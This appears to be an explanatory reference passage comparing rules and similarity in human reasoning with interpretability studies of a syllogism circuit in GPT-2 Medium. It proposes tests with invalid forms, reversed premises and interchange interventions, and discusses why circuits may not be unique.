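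Smith and colleagues concluded that there is substantial evidence that people use modus ponens in everyday problems, along with rules about contracts and causes, and the law of large numbers from statistics.

Modus ponens scores well on the criteria about content, but people can score badly on them even when they have a rule. In five category-learning experiments, Brooks and Hannah (*Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*) found that familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking features that fitted the rule equally well, even when people had been given the rule at the start. For language models, the same criteria are too easy to satisfy, since an induction head also treats all letters alike.

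The criteria about training are hard to apply to people because their education is never purely abstract. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that graduate training in law, medicine and psychology improved students' reasoning about problems with "if", while training in chemistry did not. This suggests that people can learn general principles and use them elsewhere, but such courses also include many worked cases. Researchers can completely control the additional training they give a language model. They could train it only on syllogisms about letters, then test it on syllogisms about pilots.

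People's explanations of their own reasoning can be misleading. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Brown University, describes an experiment by Reber and Lewis in which people learned to recognise strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar. Many who did this well could not explain their choices or gave an irrelevant reason. The paper also reports that small language models labelled objects well by a rule learned from examples, but did poorly when they also had to state the rule. Large Llama models could do both. The paper proposes using activation patching, which can't be done on people, to check whether one internal representation produces both the labels and the stated rule.

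### Whether experiments can separate rules from similarity

Hahn and Chater (1998) argue in *Similarity and rules* that no single criterion of this kind is decisive. They compare rules with reasoning by similarity, in which a person treats a new case like the remembered cases it most resembles.

Suppose someone meets a large, brown, furry animal that barks. If they have the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", they check those two features and ignore the rest, and the rule either applies or it doesn't. If they reason by similarity, they compare the whole animal with animals they remember and use the label of the closest match. Hahn and Chater define rule use as an exact match with something more abstract than the new case, whereas similarity involves a partial match, typically with something just as specific as the new case.

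A rule, a comparison with a typical example and a simple network can all classify animals identically. For example, a rule could define an animal as a "builder" (an invented category) if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Someone could instead picture a typical builder with all three features and accept any animal that shares at least two of them. A simple network could add a point for each feature and accept any animal with at least two points. Hahn and Chater think the difference still matters, because the processes would differ in how people learn them, how easily people can change them and how well they cope with noise.

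Several of the eight criteria don't clearly distinguish rules from other explanations. In one experiment, people did better on Wason's card problem after solving another problem of the same type (permission or obligation), even when the wording was different. A shared rule would explain this, but so would memories of earlier problems, if those memories are abstract enough to record that a problem was about permission. Similarity-based theories can also predict that some problems are harder than others, so differences in difficulty are more useful for testing particular theories than for testing whether people use rules at all.

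Evidence against similarity does not necessarily support rules, either. People who learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape can respond correctly to a shape larger than any they have seen. If they copied their response to the closest remembered shape, the press would be too short. But a single-layer network could learn to do the same, and in Hahn and Chater's terms it neither follows a rule nor compares cases. Likewise, a circuit that handles syllogisms might use neither remembered arguments nor a rule of inference.

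Mistakes could be more revealing. Suppose people learn that a category contains any object that is a triangle or is not red. Someone who misremembers "or" as "and" will think it contains only triangles that are not red, and will misjudge many objects. Someone who misremembers a single example will misjudge only objects that resemble it. Hahn and Chater knew of nobody who had used this contrast. Researchers could adapt it to language models by removing one part of a model at a time and checking whether the new mistakes affect every argument of a given form or only those about certain subjects. Widespread mistakes would not be conclusive evidence of a rule, since damage to a single remembered prototype could also cause them.

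Hahn and Chater also have a stricter standard for rule-following than Smith and colleagues. They require a representation of the rule that affects behaviour, so modus ponens does not count if it is only built into a procedure. Smith and colleagues allow built-in rules. Mental logic needs the looser standard, because a reasoner who had to consult a stated rule before every step would never reach a conclusion.

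Some psychologists have looked for evidence of two kinds of reasoning in cases where a person feels drawn to two incompatible answers. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, reply that both answers can come from rules. In a well-known puzzle, a game-show host opens one of three doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch doors. The contestant can justify either switching or staying, depending on what they assume about how the host chose the door. The competition between B and C in GPT-2 Medium is similar, since "all A are B" and "all A are C" both follow from the premises. Gigerenzer and Regier recommend replacing broad labels such as "associative" with explicit models that make testable predictions.

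### An invalid syllogism with a repeated term

The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium is explicit enough to yield such predictions. The two tests that follow are this reference's own analysis. Kim and colleagues ran neither and tested only valid forms.

The first test uses the prompt "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore all A are ...". These premises don't establish how A relates to C. For example, all cats are animals and all dogs are animals, but no cats are dogs. A reasoner limited to valid rules could not conclude C, but it could answer B, which repeats a premise. A process that only lowered the score of the repeated term would favour C, because B occurs twice in the premises and C once.

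This prediction assumes that B has no large initial lead and that the suppression can operate on this prompt, but neither assumption is safe for GPT-2 Medium. Both premises end in B, and the model usually ranks B above C even in valid forms with that arrangement of terms. C also comes before the second B, so head 11.10 cannot attend from C to that B. The model would therefore probably favour B on the invalid prompt too, and its answer would match logic only by accident.

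The answer C would therefore count against a rule, but the answer B would not count in favour of one. Comparing two prompts avoids this problem:

| Prompt | Does C follow? | Valid rules favour |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B. No C are B. Therefore no A are ... | Yes | C |
| All A are B. All C are B. Therefore all A are ... | No | B |

The letters are in the same places in both prompts, so a process that responds only to repetition and position would treat the prompts alike. A model that answers C to one and B to the other must therefore be using the words "all" and "no". It could still be using a heuristic about those words, and ruling that out would require testing other valid and invalid forms. The comparison also requires a model that gets the valid form right, which GPT-2 Medium rarely does.

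The prompt "All A are B. No B are C. Therefore all A are ..." is a better invalid test for GPT-2 Medium. Its letters are in the same places as in Barbara, so the heads that copy and suppress letters can work as Kim and colleagues describe. If those heads ignore "no", the model should rank C above B about as often as it does for Barbara, even though C contradicts the premises if there are any As. Kim and colleagues tested the valid version, which ends "Therefore no A are", and the model preferred C on 59% of those prompts. If changing "no" to "all" in the conclusion made little difference, that would be strong evidence against a rule.

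People could take these tests too, but they would need the option of answering "nothing follows", because few would offer "all A are B" as a conclusion when it is already a premise.

### Reversing the premises of Barbara

The other test reverses the order of the premises: "All B are C. All A are B. Therefore all A are ...". The conclusion still follows, and a rule that combines the two premises gives C in either order.

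The circuit should be more sensitive to reversing the premises, because head 11.10 writes its signal against B at C's position. C now comes before the second B, so at that point the model has seen B only once and has no repetition to detect. The heads that copy B can work as before, because "A are B" still occurs in the prompt, now just before "Therefore". Unless another part makes up for the missing signal, B should become more likely relative to C.

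Kim and colleagues put the premise about the conclusion's subject first in all 15 forms, so they have no results for Barbara with the premises reversed. Their Barbara prompts permuted each set of three letters, but this changed which letter played which role, not the order of the premises.

They do have results for another form in which C comes before the second B, "All B are A. Some C are B. Therefore some A are ...". GPT-2 Medium did about as well on these prompts as on Barbara, and the circuit was again both necessary and sufficient. Suppression from C to the second B cannot have contributed, so the circuit can work without that step here. However, this form may not need the step, because the words "A are" do not occur in its premises and the heads that match this pair therefore have no B to copy. Reversed Barbara does contain the pair, so it is a harder test of whether the circuit works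 without the signal at C.

A fall in accuracy alone would not confirm the prediction, because reversing the premises also moves C further from the end of the prompt, which could make it harder to copy for reasons unrelated to suppression. People are also sensitive to premise order, and a defender of mental logic can attribute that to how people take in the premises. Researchers would need to patch head 11.10 on the reversed prompts and see whether its effect at C disappears. They should also check whether head 19.1, which works at the end of the prompt and can attend to both Bs, has a larger effect than it did with the original order.

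The Qwen models would make a useful comparison because their suppression head works at the end of the prompt, after C and both Bs. Reversing the premises should weaken the signal against B much less in Qwen than in GPT-2 Medium. If it weakened the signal equally in both, the explanation based on C's position would probably be wrong.

### Predictions side by side

The table compares a general rule with a process that promotes B and then suppresses it because it is repeated. The last two columns show what researchers have tested.

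| Test | General rule | Promotion and suppression | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols | Same answer | Same answer | Tested: almost no trouble with modus ponens | Tested: the circuit also works with numbers |
| Invalid forms | No support for C | Support for C wherever suppression of B can act | Tested: people often accept invalid conclusions | Answers tested; syllogism circuit untested |
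| Premise order | Same conclusion, perhaps with more effort | Less support for C if it comes before the second B | Tested: order affects answers | Answers tested; circuit untested on reversed Barbara |
| Unbelievable content | Same answer, unless belief acts before or after the rule | Same answer, unless other parts respond to the words | Tested: strong belief bias | Tested: belief bias ranges from severe to almost absent |
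| Transfer between forms | Forms that need the same rule succeed or fail together | Forms with similarly placed terms succeed or fail together | Partly tested, by estimating one availability per rule across many arguments | Tested: placement matters a great deal in GPT-2 Medium |
| Swapping an intermediate result | The answer changes to fit the new link | No systematic change of this kind | Untested inside the brain | Untested for syllogisms |

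Researchers have most often tested models with new symbols and unbelievable content, but these tests are the least useful for telling rules from heuristics, because both apply regardless of what the letters stand for. Tests with new symbols are more useful as evidence against a third possibility, that a model has learned separate associations for particular words. High flip rates on patterns of random words are also evidence against that possibility, but those patterns involve no deduction.

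Transfer is more informative, provided that the rule theory specifies which forms a reasoner should succeed or fail on together. PSYCOP has a separate forward rule for Barbara, so a reasoner like it could succeed on Barbara and fail on a form that needs other rules. GPT-2 Medium's failures are therefore stronger evidence against a full set of rules than against a rule for Barbara alone.

The most direct test is to swap an intermediate result, which shows whether the model uses the link from A to B to reach C. This is the interchange intervention from causal abstraction. The prompt needs an extra premise, such as "All D are E", so that changing A's link from B to D should change the answer from C to E. Kim and colleagues' prompts contained only two premises, so they provided no new answer to predict.

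### How secure a circuit is

All these tests depend on having found the right parts of the model, and which parts researchers find depends on how they search. Kim and colleagues found largely different heads when they changed only the second B than when they changed all three letters. Neither intervention changed "all" to "some" or "no", so neither could reveal heads that respond to those words.

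Ablation may also hide such heads. Kim and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over prompts that seem to have had the same form as the one being tested. If a head outside the circuit detected that both premises began with "all", its average output would still carry that information, and the circuit could look sufficient even though it relied on that head. Averaging over a mixture of valid and invalid forms would better test whether the 14 heads can perform the inference on their own.

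A circuit can also depend on the exact wording of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites similar evidence that paraphrasing prompts can markedly change a circuit. The syllogism circuit passed a modest check of this kind when Kim and colleagues changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

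*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises a problem with tests of necessity. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task, but removing them harmed performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred across examples. So if removing a circuit ruins a model's deductions, that is weak evidence that the circuit is for deduction. Researchers should also report how the removal affects tasks unrelated to logic, as Nguyen and colleagues did with general knowledge questions.

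Backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found cause the opposite error, since removing a part may change nothing even if the model ordinarily uses it. Models may also use several pathways at once. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel while the model reasoned step by step. If one pathway followed a rule and another used a shortcut, removing either might leave the answer intact.

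There may be no single correct circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit "non-unique" when a different circuit reproduces the model's performance equally well, within a chosen margin. The strong version of non-uniqueness also requires that the two circuits hardly overlap. Checking every possible circuit would take far too long in a language model but is possible in a tiny network.

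Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Even this function has more than one natural description. A system could raise a score if either input is 1 and lower it again if both are, which looks like promotion followed by suppression. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, which looks more like a pair of rules.

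The researchers found 85 circuits inside the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the neurons' activity. They also started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons.

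Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers contained 3,209 working circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they might allow fewer explanations than these networks did, but nobody has shown this.

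For a comparison between rules and heuristics, the problem is somewhat less serious than these figures make it look. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, but which neurons are involved makes no difference to whether a model uses a rule. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise they added, so there are no new cases on which rival explanations could disagree. Syllogisms do allow new cases, because researchers can use any terms, add premises or change the quantifiers. They can accept many circuits for Barbara as long as the circuits make the same predictions about invalid forms and swapped links.

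Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. That is reasonable for many practical purposes. But if a rule-based explanation and a heuristic one predict the same behaviour on every available test, their usefulness does not show whether the model follows a rule.

### Why nobody can patch a person

Researchers cannot use activation patching on a human brain, because it requires recording activity precisely and writing it back. Scanners and electrodes capture only a blurred or partial record, and no instrument can write a recorded pattern back into the same cells. A person also remembers the first problem when given the second. A language model can start each run in exactly the same state, so any difference in its answer must come from the researchers' change.

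Psychologists use several substitutes, of which priming comes closest to adding something to the process, since an earlier problem or a briefly flashed premise changes the state in which a person begins. But the experimenter does not control which internal representation changes. In studies of language, people who hear a sentence with a certain structure are more likely to produce another with the same structure. Hahn and Chater point out that stored examples could explain this as well as a grammatical rule could.

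If people chain from A to B to C, response times should rise with each added link and fall when the first link is easier. Response times can therefore test PSYCOP against a particular rival that predicts a different order of difficulty. They cannot rule out heuristics as a class, because a process that adds up cues might also take longer when the cues conflict.

Brain damage is a natural form of ablation, as in the two men with aphasia who could still solve logical puzzles. After brain damage, some people can no longer read irregularly spelled words but can still sound out regular ones, while others can no longer apply the usual correspondences between letters and sounds. Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that readers have a set of rules and a separate store of exceptions. Hahn and Chater reply that the brain might have two routes without either containing rules. Researchers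 also cannot choose where an injury falls, and the brain may reorganise itself afterwards, much as backup heads take over in GPT-2 small.

Recordings of brain activity are more like the logit lens than like patching. A recording might show that a person represents B before C while solving Barbara. That would fit a chain of two inferences, but it would also fit a person who considers B as an answer and then rejects it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the representation of B and see what happens to C.

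Altering a written deduction is a cruder way to do this that would work for both people and models. An experimenter could give people a half-finished deduction with one step changed and ask them to continue it, as Jia and Mu did with language models. For example, the experimenter might add the premise "All D are E" and replace the step "so it is B" with "so it is D". People who reason from the written step should then conclude E, while people who go back to the original premises should still reach C. The experimenter would have to tell participants to accept every step, since a careful reasoner who noticed the error would correct it.
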